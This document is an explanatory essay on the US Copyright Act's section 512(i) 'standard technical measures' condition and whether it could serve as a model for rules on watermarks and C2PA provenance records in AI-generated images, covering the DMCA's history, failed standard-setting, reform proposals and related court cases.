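# Standard technical measures under section 512(i) as a model for marking AI-generated content

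## What does section 512(i) require, and how can AI-generated content be marked?

Section 512(i) of the US Copyright Act sets conditions an online service must meet to be protected from copyright damages. One condition is that the service accommodate "standard technical measures" (STMs), which are tools that copyright owners and online services have agreed on for identifying or protecting copyrighted works. AI companies now put watermarks and records of origin into the images, sound, video and text their systems generate. It is an open question whether a similar rule could govern those marks.

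### The bargain of 1998

Congress enacted section 512 in October 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Copyright owners wanted help against online infringement, and internet companies wanted relief from uncertain and potentially crippling damages for what their users copied. The U.S. Copyright Office (2022) describes the section as an attempt to serve both aims. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls the outcome a "grand bargain" in which online services are shielded from most forms of liability in exchange for cooperating with copyright owners against infringement by their customers.

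The shelter consists of four safe harbors. A safe harbor is a rule that shields a party from liability if it meets stated conditions, and each of the four covers a different thing that a company (a "service provider", in the statutory term) does with other people's material. In the text of the U.S. Code's *Title 17* they run as follows:

- Section 512(a) covers transmission, as when an internet access company passes a user's files along automatically, without choosing or altering them.
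- Section 512(b) covers caching, the temporary storage of copies so that later visitors can have them without a trip to the original site.
- Section 512(c) covers hosting, meaning storage at a user's direction, which is what a video site or a social network does.
- Section 512(d) covers linking, by search engines and directories among others.

Each harbor has its own conditions. A host must either not know of the infringement or act quickly once it learns of it. It must not profit directly from infringing activity it could control, and it must take material down after a proper notice. An access company has no takedown duty. Subsection (n) treats the functions separately, so a company that loses the hosting harbor can still claim the linking harbor for its search engine.

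The protection mainly covers claims for money, including damages, costs and attorneys' fees. A court can still issue limited injunctions, such as an order to close a particular subscriber's account.

Section 512(i) adds two threshold conditions that apply to all four safe harbors. The service provider must have, reasonably implement, and tell its subscribers about a policy of terminating the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". It must also accommodate, and not interfere with, "standard technical measures".

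A provider that fails the STM condition loses its safe harbor, but the failure is not itself illegal, and a copyright owner must still sue and win. Subsection (l) bars courts from counting the loss of the safe harbor against the provider's other defenses. How strongly the condition pushes a service to comply therefore depends on how much the service fears ordinary copyright damages.

Under subsection (m), a provider need not monitor its service for infringement to keep its safe harbor, "except to the extent consistent with a standard technical measure". Recognizing an STM could therefore require providers to do some monitoring, which helps to explain why the definition is so demanding.

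### What counts as a standard technical measure

Section 512(i)(2) first defines a standard technical measure (STM) by its purpose. It must be "used by copyright owners to identify or protect copyrighted works". A spam filter does not meet this definition, even if every service on the internet runs one. Identifying and protecting are separate functions. For example, a database can identify a song in an upload without blocking anything, while the copy protection on a DVD keeps people from copying the film.

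A measure that passes this opening test must then satisfy three further limbs.

Under limb (A), a "broad consensus" of copyright owners and service providers must have "developed" the measure in an "open, fair, voluntary, multi-industry standards process". A matching system that one video site built alone for its own use would fail this test, however well it worked. The congressional committees expected established standards bodies or ad hoc groups to develop such measures, and gave the ad hoc process behind DVD copy protection as their example.

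The wording leaves much unsettled. In *Standard Technical Measures and Section 512* (2022), a call for public comments, the U.S. Copyright Office asked what level of agreement makes a consensus "broad" and whether part of an industry could adopt its own STM. Read literally, the word "developed" excludes a tool that one company invented and everybody else adopted. The Office later recommended that Congress replace the word with "designated".

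Limb (B) requires the measure to be "available to any person on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms", which standards lawyers call RAND terms. A tool whose owner licenses it only to the major film studios would fail this test. The Copyright Office reads the limb as a condition for becoming an STM, so a tool does not qualify if its owner refuses to share it. The limb does not force the owner to share, as some commenters had hoped it would. To interpret "reasonable", the Office would look to how standards organisations license patents that are essential to a technical standard.

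Limb (C) rules out a measure that would cause service providers "substantial costs" or place "substantial burdens" on their systems or networks. A scanner that required a small image host to buy many new servers would presumably fail. The statute gives no figure or method for deciding what is substantial. Only service providers' costs matter, so an expensive measure can still qualify if copyright owners bear the expense.

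Most commenters who responded to the Copyright Office in 2022 thought that no existing technology met the full definition of a standard technical measure. A mark on an AI-generated picture would fail the definition's opening requirement, before its three numbered conditions were even considered, because the mark is applied by the company that runs the AI system, not by a copyright owner. The mark also shows that a machine made the picture; it doesn't identify a copyrighted work. Section 512(i) can therefore only be a model for a new rule on AI-generated content.

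### One image, from prompt to feed

Here, a mark is any machine-readable sign of a file's origin. It can be a watermark, which is a detectable pattern in the content, or provenance data, which is information about origin and editing history that accompanies the file. The term excludes visible labels. A user can ask ChatGPT to add one to a picture, but OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT images* distinguishes such labels from the machine-readable signals.

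OpenAI marks images from ChatGPT with a signed provenance record in the C2PA format and a watermark called SynthID. C2PA refers to both the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, and the specification it publishes. Users see these records under the name Content Credentials.

The AI provider's software builds the C2PA record, called a manifest, when the picture is made. The manifest starts with assertions, which are statements about the file. For a generated image, C2PA's guidance for implementers calls for a "created" action with the source type "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", the code for output from a trained model. At least one assertion must be a hard binding, the C2PA specification's term for a cryptographic hash of the file. The hash is a number computed from the file's bytes, and it changes if any of those bytes change. The software lists all the assertions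 in a claim and signs the claim with a private key.

Anyone with C2PA software can read the result, because the specification is public. The software checks the signature, looks for the signer's certificate issuer on a list of trusted issuers, and recomputes the hash to compare it with the recorded one. If all three checks pass, the reader knows who signed and that the bound content has not changed since.

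NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US standards agency, compares the signature to a notary's because it shows that the signer attested to the metadata at a certain time. It does not show that the metadata is true. The C2PA format also separates the signer's own assertions from those it only gathered, such as a caption typed by the user.

An editing program that supports C2PA adds its own manifest and keeps the earlier one as an "ingredient", so a history builds up. Later editors may delete some of the older assertions, for example to protect privacy, but the specification forbids deleting the record of actions or the hash.

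The watermark changes the pixels. NIST lists SynthID, from Google DeepMind, among the methods in which a machine-learning system learns to alter content in ways that people hardly notice but a matching detector can read. With the simplest kind, a "zero-bit" watermark, a detector can tell only whether the watermark is present. Other watermarks carry an identifier or a short message.

Designers have to trade these qualities against one another. Repeating data across the picture makes the data harder to erase but leaves less room for other information. Altering the pixels more strongly makes room for more information but visibly damages the picture. Detection is also statistical, with some false alarms and misses, whereas a hash either matches or does not.

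Only people with access to a watermark's detector can read it. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), distinguishes private watermarks, which only insiders can read; restricted ones, which trusted parties can read under licence; and public ones. Google's SynthID has moved towards public detection. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a public Google detector on October 7 for content from Google's AI and from partners' tools. The detector covers four companies and bars bulk queries, according to the trade journalist Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

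OpenAI runs its own checker, which also works through a programming interface but recognises only signals from OpenAI's tools. A person can now check one suspicious picture fairly easily, provided they use the right detector, but a social network would find it much harder to test every upload for every company's watermark.

Under the Microsoft definition, a watermark is public if its detector is open to the public. NIST uses the word more strictly, for schemes in which everything needed for detection is available to everyone. A web page that processes one query at a time does not meet NIST's definition unless the owner also releases what the detector needs to run. The difference will matter for any rule that borrows the words "available to any person".

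A fingerprint adds nothing to the file, so it is not a mark in the sense used here, though it can serve some of the same purposes. To fingerprint the flooded street picture, OpenAI or somebody else would run an algorithm over the finished image and store the resulting short code in a database entry, which would hold all the information about the picture's origin. Later, anyone with the algorithm and access to the database could compute the code for a picture in circulation and look for a match.

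Copyright owners already supply reference files for comparison with uploads. An AI provider could in principle supply such files for everything its model has produced, but when NIST surveyed the field in 2024, it found no extensive study of whether that would be effective, affordable or acceptable for privacy.

### What recompression does

The user now posts the picture, and the social network converts it into a smaller JPEG that looks the same to a viewer. The C2PA specification calls the new file a "rendition", meaning the same content in a different encoding. Its bytes are different, so the hash in the manifest no longer matches, and the manifest would fail validation even if the network copied it across faithfully. For the smaller file to have a valid manifest, the network's software would have to write and sign a new one that includes the original as an ingredient.

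Social platforms commonly strip metadata, including the manifest, when people share files. NIST notes that the reason can be benign, such as protecting users' privacy. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes open-source C2PA tools, adds in *Durable Content Credentials* that a platform's software may not support the standard yet.

The watermark is in the pixels, so it is copied with them. Google DeepMind built SynthID so that a detector could still read the watermark after cropping, compression or a screenshot (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). How well watermarks resist deliberate removal is a separate question. Whether a fingerprint still matches after an image is altered depends on its type. An exact hash of the file no longer matches after recompression, but a "soft" or perceptual hash, computed from a coarse version of the picture, should stay the same or nearly so.

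At this point a viewer who checks the picture can learn little more than that an OpenAI tool made it, because the details were in the manifest. Those details may be recoverable if the watermark carries an identifier and someone kept a copy of the manifest online. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's procedure, software reads the identifier from the watermark, uses it to look up the stored manifest, and compares the picture with a fingerprint in that manifest. The comparison guards against someone copying the watermark from one picture into another to pass off the first picture's history as the second's.

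A manifest recovered in this way gives a slightly different assurance from one that arrived intact, because its hash matches the original file and not the smaller one. The C2PA specification does not allow a watermark or fingerprint to replace that hash. Young and colleagues still count recovery through a watermark among the methods that can give high-confidence results, provided that the AI provider created and signed the manifest in a secure environment. They do not include recovery through fingerprints alone. Different pictures can produce the same soft hash, so they recommend that a person review possible matches, which is expensive at scale.

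If the check finds nothing, the viewer learns very little. The picture may come from a camera, from an AI tool outside the scheme, or from one inside it whose marks were later lost.

Text is harder to mark. A text watermark usually biases the model's choice of each next word, leaving a statistical pattern that a detector can find if the passage is long enough and nobody has paraphrased it. Ordinary metadata is lost when a reader copies a paragraph from one program to another. To prevent this, version 2.3 of the C2PA specification allows the manifest to be written into the text as invisible Unicode characters. Young and colleagues limited their analysis to images, audio and video, where they judge the methods more mature.

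### Adding, preserving and checking

The history of the flooded street includes three jobs that any marking rule has to assign: adding the mark, preserving it and checking it. These correspond roughly to creation, publication and consumption, the stages into which NIST divides the life of synthetic content.

The AI provider is the most natural party to add the mark, because it knows for certain where the picture came from. Assigning the task is harder when no provider is involved. Most watermarking is extra software around the model, so a person who runs a model from its source code can usually switch the watermark off by editing that code.

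Preserving a mark is the job of platforms, meaning services such as social networks and search engines that distribute what users post, and of every editing program and file converter that handles the file. A platform preserves a robust watermark mostly by leaving it alone, but preserving a manifest takes active work because ordinary processing breaks it. Fingerprinting leaves nothing in the file to preserve, but someone has to keep a database running.

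Checking means running a detector and telling someone the result. A viewer can do it on a web page, or a platform can do it for every upload and show a label. Young and colleagues would have platforms display validated C2PA information by default and withhold weaker signals from the general public, or at least mark them clearly as weaker. They also point out that checking conflicts with the other jobs, because an attacker with free access to a watermark detector can alter a picture repeatedly until the detector stops responding. They therefore want additional safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, in place before anyone opens a detector to the public.

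Section 512(i) roughly requires service providers to preserve standard technical measures. It leaves the rest to copyright owners, who have their own reasons to apply a measure to their works and look for matches. AI-generated content has no equivalent party. A viewer who wants to know where an image of a flooded street came from did not make it, and the person who posted it may prefer that nobody finds out. Copying the 1998 condition word for word would therefore require platforms to protect marks that no one was required to add or read.

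## Why has no standard technical measure been recognised since 1998?

In 28 years, copyright owners and online services have not agreed on any standard technical measure. Copyright owners mostly blame the services, which can block a measure by withholding their agreement. Services and their allies answer that the internet is too varied for such standards and that voluntary tools already serve the purpose. Commenters on several sides also say the definition is too vague to apply.

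### The record from 1998 to 2026

In *Senate Report 105-190*, published in 1998, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that technology was "likely to be the solution" to many of the issues between copyright owners and service providers. It urged everyone affected to begin voluntary talks between industries "expeditiously". The committee had no strong preference about whether the talks took place in a standards body or in an ad hoc group like the one behind DVD copy protection.

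Congress left copyright owners and service providers to agree on standard technical measures themselves. Section 512(i) names no convener, sets no deadline and provides no fallback if the talks fail. It also gives nobody the job of announcing that a measure qualifies. Whether a measure qualifies would most likely come up in a lawsuit, when a copyright owner argued that a service had lost its safe harbor by ignoring it.

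In 2020, after five years of study, the U.S. Copyright Office found that "not a single technology" had become a standard technical measure. It suggested loosening the wording of the consensus requirement and giving the Office power to oversee the development of measures. Senators Patrick Leahy and Thom Tillis, the leaders of the Senate's intellectual property subcommittee, pressed the Office to do more. The Office held three online sessions that September and opened a formal inquiry in April 2022, which drew 57 comments.

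A few of those commenters thought that STMs already existed. Pex, a company with its own matching technology, cited fingerprinting and web crawling. The PLUS Coalition, a picture-licensing initiative, cited its own services, and two music trade groups gave several examples. These commenters were in the minority, and in its letter to the senators that December the Office reported "deep disagreement" about what to do.

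Congress has not adopted the changes that the U.S. Copyright Office proposed in the letter, and the Office's page about the study lists nothing later. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, did not ask for the changes again in testimony to the Senate in May 2026. *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (Perlmutter, 2026) mentions STMs only in a list of past studies. The Register's priorities for legislation instead included a federal right against unauthorised digital replicas and court orders to block foreign piracy sites.

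Legis1's *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (2026) describes a June 30 House hearing where lawmakers and witnesses repeatedly called for updating the DMCA, mainly because of foreign piracy sites and generative AI. Members of both chambers have since introduced related site-blocking bills, according to Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*. Copyright owners who seek site blocking don't need a consensus, because a court can order an internet access company to block a site without the company's agreement.

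### Why a service might prefer to have no standard

In its 2022 comments, the Copyright Alliance blamed online services for the lack of STMs. It argued that each new STM gives a service another way to lose its safe harbor, because the service must accommodate every STM to keep it. It also argued that a service that stays out of the talks can later claim the measure never had the "broad consensus" that the law requires. Publishers, film studios, record companies and the Authors Guild made similar arguments.

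An example with invented figures shows how the incentive works. Suppose a video site would expect to pay $1 million a year in copyright damages and legal fees if it had no safe harbor. Supporting a proposed fingerprinting standard would cost it $200,000 a year. It would still face a 5% chance of a court finding its support inadequate and removing the safe harbor, which adds an expected cost of $50,000.

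| Situation | Cost of supporting the measure | Expected copyright liability | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No STM exists | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| An STM exists and the site supports it | $200,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| An STM exists and the site ignores it | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Once the STM exists, the site will support it, because doing so costs $250,000 and losing the safe harbor would cost $1 million. The condition then works as Congress intended. But the site also has a say in whether the STM comes into existence, and if it never does, the site pays nothing. A harsher penalty makes the site more reluctant to help create one. If its liability without the safe harbor were $10 million, the same 5% risk would have an expected cost of $500,000, raising the total cost of supporting the STM to $700,000.

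Even a site that would save money by using a technology has a reason to keep it from becoming a standard. Suppose that fingerprinting cut the site's cost of handling takedown notices by $300,000 a year. The site would then be $50,000 better off with fingerprinting as an STM than with no fingerprinting. It would be $100,000 better off if it installed the same software voluntarily, because a voluntary tool does not put the safe harbor at risk.

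It is harder to say how much this explains. According to the Consumer Technology Association, standards bodies usually take "broad consensus" to mean more than a majority but not necessarily unanimity. If the term has that meaning here, one site cannot block a measure alone, and many services would have to withhold support. They would not need to conspire, because each would have similar incentives.

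There is little evidence that services held back. When the Copyright Alliance explained what had hindered adoption, it did not name any service that had left a negotiation or any proposal that services had rejected. The record would be just as empty if nobody had ever made a serious proposal. Still, the U.S. Copyright Office accepted the reasoning, writing that section 512(i) "may inadvertently discourage" services from cooperating with copyright owners.

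Under the Office's reading of limb (B), a company that owns a useful technology can also block its recognition by refusing to license it on RAND terms. The Copyright Alliance wanted the duty to license fairly to apply only after a measure had been recognised, so that an owner could not prevent recognition by refusing access.

The legal risk for internet providers changed in March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided a case about Cox, an internet access company whose subscribers had infringed music copyrights. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* records that all nine justices agreed Cox was not contributorily liable, meaning liable for helping others to infringe. Under the majority's rule, knowing that customers will infringe is no longer enough, and Cox would have had to induce the infringement or provide a service tailored to it.

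Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected that the majority's rule left the safe harbor with no practical effect. According to the law firm MSK, she pointed out that Cox's own lawyer had conceded at oral argument that the safe harbor would do nothing from then on. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that, in the majority's view, the DMCA only adds defenses and does not affect how far liability extends. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* predicts that most services will still follow the DMCA's requirements to gain extra protection.

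In the example, suppose that *Cox* cuts the video site's expected liability without a safe harbor from $1 million to $100,000. Supporting the STM would then cost the site $205,000 in all, and ignoring it would cost $100,000. On these figures, the site would still have a reason to block an STM, but it would no longer have a reason to comply with one if it existed.

### Why the DVD process succeeded

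The committees' favourite example came from an industry in which companies could not easily refuse to negotiate. Drawing on the law professor Pamela Samuelson, the U.S. Copyright Office says in a footnote that the film industry owned major patents for DVD players, which forced the other companies to negotiate. A manufacturer that refused risked having no player it could lawfully sell.

Suppose the video site needed a licence from the film studios to operate, and the licence was worth $5 million a year to it. The first row of the table would no longer be zero, and the site would accept a standard costing $250,000 without much argument. But nobody needs a studio's patent to run a website where people post videos. Copyright owners could ask online services to negotiate and could sue over infringement, but they had nothing comparable to withhold. The DVD talks were therefore a poor guide to what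 would happen online.

In 1998, Congress required analog video recorders to recognise one copy-protection technology by name, Macrovision, a signal that interferes with copying. Senator Ernest Hollings recalled in *Senate Hearing 107-1154* that industry had agreed before Congress legislated. Congress then had only one technology and one kind of machine to write into law. For online services, it wrote the obligation first and left the industries to find a technology.

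### A vague definition and a varied internet

Vague wording can stop a standard even when nobody is trying to block it. If the participants don't know how many industries must agree, they can't tell when they have finished. They also have little reason to pay for the work if a court may decide years later that one more industry should have taken part.

The Digital Media Association, which represents streaming services, told the Copyright Office about DDEX, a set of standards that music companies use to exchange data about recordings. Copyright owners and services cooperated on DDEX, and it is used across the music industry, but the association conceded that it is "not a multi-industry process", so it does not meet the wording of section 512(i). Agreement was also easier in this case because DDEX mostly serves companies that already do business with each other. Agreeing on a format for licensed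 songs is less threatening to a service than agreeing on how to police its users' uploads.

Some of the services' allies deny that the definition needs fixing or that the absence of STMs is a failure. Engine (2022), a group representing startups, asked lawmakers to leave the definition unchanged, arguing that young companies depend on legal certainty. The think tank R Street and 31 other organisations, companies and academics wrote to the Senate in 2022 that no standards had emerged largely because the internet's uses, technologies and media had become so diverse. Amazon, Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also stressed this diversity or the success of voluntary tools.

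Engine illustrated the point with imaginary startups that don't have much of a piracy problem, but to which an audio-matching standard could in principle apply. One is a site where local gardeners arrange to swap seeds and plants. Almost everything on it is text and photographs, but the software accepts other files, and a user who meant to post a picture of her roses uploads a song with "roses" in the title. Another runs a video-calling tool on which copyrighted music sometimes plays in the background.

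The variety of online services is a good reason to doubt that one measure could suit them all, but it does less to explain why there is no standard technical measure for a narrower use, such as recorded music on large video sites. The Copyright Alliance noted that several large services, including Facebook, SoundCloud, Twitch and Vimeo, already used fingerprinting or filtering systems by 2022. The technology was common where it was most useful, yet no group of industries had turned it into a shared standard.

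### Content ID and other voluntary tools

YouTube's Content ID, the best-known of these systems, compares users' uploads with reference files from the copyright owners who have access to it. After a match, the owner can leave the video up and collect advertising money from it, which neither side could get from an ordinary takedown notice.

Amazon, Google and the Computer & Communications Industry Association told the U.S. Copyright Office that tools of this kind had made STMs unnecessary or unworkable. The Office agreed that companies have strong incentives to build effective measures on their own, and that many of these measures go beyond what section 512 requires. A library group added that copyright owners already have separate legal protection for digital locks and for the ownership information attached to their works. Neither protection depends on a standards process.

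Content ID would probably not qualify as an STM. The Copyright Alliance observed that it fails a broad reading of "multi-industry" because YouTube developed it without involving a wide range of industries beyond those directly affected by infringement on YouTube. Its restricted access would also be a problem under limb (B).

The main complaint about voluntary tools was limited access. Many commenters said that services strike deals with large rightsholders, sometimes sharing revenue with them, and exclude small creators. The Copyright Alliance also said that even owners with access to Meta's Rights Manager sometimes see only a blurred image of a possible match, so they cannot tell whether the use is lawful. Some individual creators, by contrast, reported that matching tools often misidentify their own work as infringing, and feared that more standards would lead to more false claims that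 they could not afford to fight.

Voluntary tools probably made the search for a standard less urgent, because the companies best placed to negotiate one already had something that worked. But the tools did not satisfy even the largest copyright owners. The trade groups for film studios and record companies both supported a bill under which the government would choose the measures.

In 2022, the Copyright Alliance listed technologies that it said could identify and protect works, but it did not claim that any of them was an STM. One came from C2PA, a coalition then about a year old, whose signed records now accompany many AI-generated images.

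### Two changes to the consensus rule

The U.S. Copyright Office chose to amend the definition. Its first proposal would clarify that "broad consensus" and "multi-industry" require substantial agreement only among the industries that a measure directly affects, meaning those whose works or services the technology would apply to. A tool for recognising sound recordings would thus need support from record companies and the services that carry music, but not from photographers. One trade association disagreed, arguing that an STM should apply to all kinds of copyrighted works.

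The second proposal would change "developed" to "designated" in limb (A), so that a privately built tool could qualify if a broad consensus later accepted it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and others objected that a private tool may suit its maker's systems and impose unexpected costs on everyone else. The Office answered that such a tool would be unlikely to win a consensus. A third proposal would add a list of factors for judging whether a measure's costs are substantial.

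These changes would help in a case like DDEX, where the industries concerned already agree, but they would do little to change the services' incentives. A fingerprinting standard directly affects the video site in the example, so the site would still have a say, and it would still save $250,000 a year by opposing the standard. The Office expected its first change to lower the threshold only "slightly".

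Narrower groups also raise the problem of deciding who belongs to which. Engine warned that a startup sued over a user's upload might first have to prove in court what sub-industry it was in. Engine estimated that taking such a lawsuit through the evidence-gathering stage costs about $500,000. The average startup with early "seed" funding has a total budget of about $55,000 a month, so the lawsuit would use up about nine months' budget.

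A few commenters suggested changing the penalty instead. Services would have less reason to resist if they lost something smaller than the safe harbor, or gained something by cooperating. In the example, a reward worth more than $250,000 a year would persuade the site to negotiate. The U.S. Copyright Office was open to the idea but had received no concrete proposal. Many commenters opposed any change to the penalty, including the Copyright Alliance, which had itself argued that the penalty discourages services from taking part.

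### Should the government choose?

Leahy and Tillis proposed a more forceful plan in March 2022, the Strengthening Measures to Advance Rights Technologies (SMART) Copyright Act. The bill would have kept the consensus route in section 512(i), with amendments, and added a section 514 for "designated technical measures". Every three years the government would consider which technologies to designate. The Library of Congress would formally run the process, but the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library, was expected to do the work.

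The bill would have removed the veto, because a service could no longer have blocked a measure by not taking part. Under section 512(i), a service that ignores an STM only loses a defense, but the bill would have let copyright owners sue a service for failing to use a designated measure. Engine pointed out that they could have sued even a startup that had never hosted an infringing file.

Supporters of a government role told the U.S. Copyright Office that only the government could bring all the necessary parties together. They argued that services would also know their obligations in advance, without waiting for a court to decide whether a measure qualified. The Office already dealt with difficult technical questions when it reviewed exceptions to the ban on breaking digital locks every three years, they said, and it could hire more staff or consult NIST. Even the Motion Picture Association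 feared, however, that services with sophisticated systems might fall back to a "lowest common denominator" once the government had set one.

The opponents' letter that R Street signed attacked the plan on several grounds:

- The Copyright Office has no engineers and no expertise in cybersecurity or competition, yet it would be deciding how digital products work.
- Companies that sell matching software would lobby to have their own products designated, with a captive market as the prize.
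- Infringers would find a way around a new measure within months, and services would have to keep it until the next review.
- The government normally endorses standards that open standards bodies have developed, and does not pick technologies for private industry itself.

Engine added that startups would rarely have the time or the lawyers to take part. Large rightsholders' groups already appear regularly in the Copyright Office's proceedings, so a designated measure would probably reflect their needs. A public proceeding must also explain how a technology works, which would help people who want to evade it.

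Some supporters tried to meet these objections by proposing separate measures for particular industries and types of service. A school's discussion board, for instance, might not have to accommodate a filter. Others replied that the boundaries between industries are too blurred for that. The Office also considered a narrower scheme that would cover only tools for identifying works, such as fingerprinting, and leave out automatic blocking. Even under this scheme, a service might become liable for infringement if it changed its programming interface without warning the companies whose tools relied on it, because the tools could stop working there.

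The U.S. Copyright Office turned down the power to designate STMs, calling it "not viable in practice", although it had suggested a regulatory role for itself only two years earlier. It knew from its three-yearly review of digital locks how much work such proceedings take. It thought the money and staff Congress was likely to offer would be too little, even with the chief technology advisor that the bill would have created. It also doubted that any government process could keep up with the technology, and preferred to remove obstacles to private standard-setting first.

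The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2023. If it were revived, the Copyright Office might by then be under presidential control. In June 2026 the House passed H.R. 6028, which would make the Register a presidential appointee with wider powers. Mullin (2026), in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, criticised H.R. 6028 as a fundamental change presented as a technical reorganisation. Presidential control would not supply the missing engineers, and it would give the losers in a designation dispute another reason to call the choice political.

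The U.S. Copyright Office also wanted to keep section 512(i). Re:Create, a coalition that opposes stricter copyright rules, had asked for repeal, arguing that voluntary tools made standard technical measures unnecessary and that mandatory ones could endanger security and privacy. The Office replied that the provision was part of the 1998 bargain and had not been shown to cause harm. That is a weak defense of a rule that has never had a measure to apply to. Its better argument was that some voluntary tools already in use might qualify if Congress clarified the definition.

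## What counts as accommodating a measure or interfering with it?

Under section 512(i), a service provider qualifies for the safe harbors only if it "accommodates and does not interfere with" standard technical measures, but section 512 defines neither verb. The phrase could require a platform to install a measure and run it on every upload, or only to leave the measure alone. Courts have not had to choose between these readings because no copyright owner has yet proved that a standard technical measure exists.

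### Three readings of the duty

Most of the copyright owners' groups that addressed the point in 2022 told the U.S. Copyright Office that the words require a service to adopt and use STMs. These groups included publishers, film studios, record companies and the Copyright Alliance. The Wikimedia Foundation thought a service only had to avoid interfering with measures that copyright owners use. The Authors Guild agreed with Wikimedia, although it represents writers, so the split does not quite follow the parties' interests.

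The wording can be read to support either a narrow or a wider duty. If the whole duty were to avoid interfering, the word "accommodates" would add nothing. Subsection (m) also offers some support for the wider duty, because it allows for some monitoring where a standard technical measure calls for it. But accommodating someone else's tool normally means making room for it, which is less than operating it.

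The U.S. Copyright Office took the middle view that a provider must enable copyright owners to use an STM and must not hinder them, but need not adopt or run the measure itself. The Office also advised Congress against adding a duty to deploy STMs, because that could give outsiders too much power over how a service builds and runs its systems.

The choice of reading affects which measures can qualify, because whether a measure's costs are too high under limb (C) depends on what the provider has to do. It costs a video site little to let a record company's software search its public pages, but scanning every upload itself could cost the site a great deal. The reading that most copyright owners prefer could therefore leave them with fewer STMs.

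### A marked picture under each reading

Suppose the AI-generated picture of a flooded street reaches a social network with its C2PA manifest and its watermark intact, and that a new rule with the same two verbs recognises both marks as standard measures. The network's duties would then look roughly like this:

| Reading | Manifest | Watermark | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy the measure | Validate it, then sign a new one for the smaller JPEG | Leave it in place | The network runs a detector on every upload |
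| Make its use possible | Keep it available to viewers | Leave it in place | The network lets other people's detectors reach the picture |
| Do not hinder it | Do not set out to remove it | Do not set out to remove it | No duty |

The watermark causes little trouble under the two narrower readings because it usually survives ordinary compression. The manifest is harder because a network that drops metadata from every file destroys manifests without targeting them. This counts as interference only if the test is effect rather than purpose, in which case most large social networks interfere every day.

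Under the middle reading, the network would have to run C2PA software itself to pass on a valid manifest with the resized picture, a task the Copyright Office's reading was supposed to spare it. It could avoid this by offering the original file for download, or by storing the original manifest where a viewer's software can find it. Viewers could then check the picture without the network checking anything.

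### Stripped metadata in court

Photographers often put their names and copyright details in a picture's metadata, and many websites delete metadata automatically on upload. Several photographers and agencies have argued that a website should lose its safe harbor for doing this. These disputes are the closest existing parallel to a dispute over a platform that strips manifests.

In *Gardner v. Cafepress Inc. et al* (S.D. Cal. 2014), Steven Gardner sued CafePress, which prints users' images on shirts, bags and mugs. Users had uploaded copies of his wildlife pictures, and he offered evidence that the upload process deleted copyright information from image metadata. CafePress replied that the deletion was automatic and that Gardner had no evidence of a broad consensus behind using metadata to protect copyright.

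The court refused to decide the point in CafePress's favour without a trial. It thought metadata seemed an "easy and economical way to attach copyright information to an image", and left open whether a broad consensus of copyright owners and service providers had developed that use. This reasoning is thin, because low cost helps a measure satisfy limb (C) but is not evidence of the consensus that limb (A) requires. The court also did not distinguish between failing to accommodate a measure and interfering with it, and treated the deletion as possibly one or both.

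EFF, the digital rights group, argued in a brief that the ruling was dangerous for online speech and innovation. It objected in particular to the suggestion that image metadata might be an STM, because a site that automatically stripped metadata could then lose its protection.

Five years later, Judge Walker of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, examined the same argument much more closely in *BWP Media v. Polyvore*. Polyvore ran a website with a tool for clipping images from other sites. BWP Media, whose images users had clipped, argued that Polyvore had interfered with an STM by altering the images' metadata. Walker rejected this argument in a separate opinion that did not speak for the whole court.

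BWP's main evidence was a set of guidelines from 2010 by the Metadata Working Group, whose members were Adobe, Apple, Canon, Microsoft, Nokia and Sony. Walker found several things wrong with it:

- Six software and hardware companies are not a broad consensus of copyright owners and service providers. Some of them did not appear to be service providers at all, and BWP had not shown that copyright owners agreed.
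- The guidelines listed the preservation of metadata as a goal, which is not the same as an existing standard.
- They accepted that deleting metadata can be a "legitimate design choice", and they left any extra protection for copyright details to each application.

BWP also cited the photo metadata standard of the International Press Telecommunications Council, a news industry body. Walker answered that this standard covers how people add metadata to a picture, so it hardly shows that anyone has agreed not to remove the metadata. Companies that mark AI-generated content might likewise all write manifests in one format without any platform having agreed to preserve them.

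Walker also put the burden of proof on the copyright owner who asserts that something is an STM, although a service that wants the safe harbor must generally show that it qualifies. Judges cannot declare that a common practice has become a standard, because Congress left that to the industries. Walker would still have sent the case back to the lower court, since it was unclear why Polyvore had made extra copies of the images.

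### Blocking access and removing watermarks

A service can also defeat a detection tool without altering the file. In the Ninth Circuit's *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Ccbill Llc* (2007), the publisher of an adult magazine sued CCBill, which processed payments for websites that had allegedly posted the magazine's pictures. Weintraub's *The Ninth Circuit Clarifies the “Safe Harbor” Provisions* (2007), a law firm's account of the case, reports the publisher's argument that CCBill had interfered with standard technical measures by blocking the publisher's access.

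The appeals court did not decide whether that was right. According to EFF's *Perfect 10, Inc. v. CCBill LLC*, it told the lower court to determine whether access to a website is an STM and, if so, whether CCBill had interfered with it. The publisher faced a difficulty, since nobody developed the practice of visiting websites in a standards process. But the underlying complaint would apply to AI marks too, because a platform could leave every watermark intact and still make them useless by blocking the detectors that look for them.

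Another part of the Ninth Circuit's opinion limits such blocking even when no STM is involved. The court held that a provider has not implemented the required repeat-infringer policy if it actively prevents copyright owners from collecting the information they need for takedown notices.

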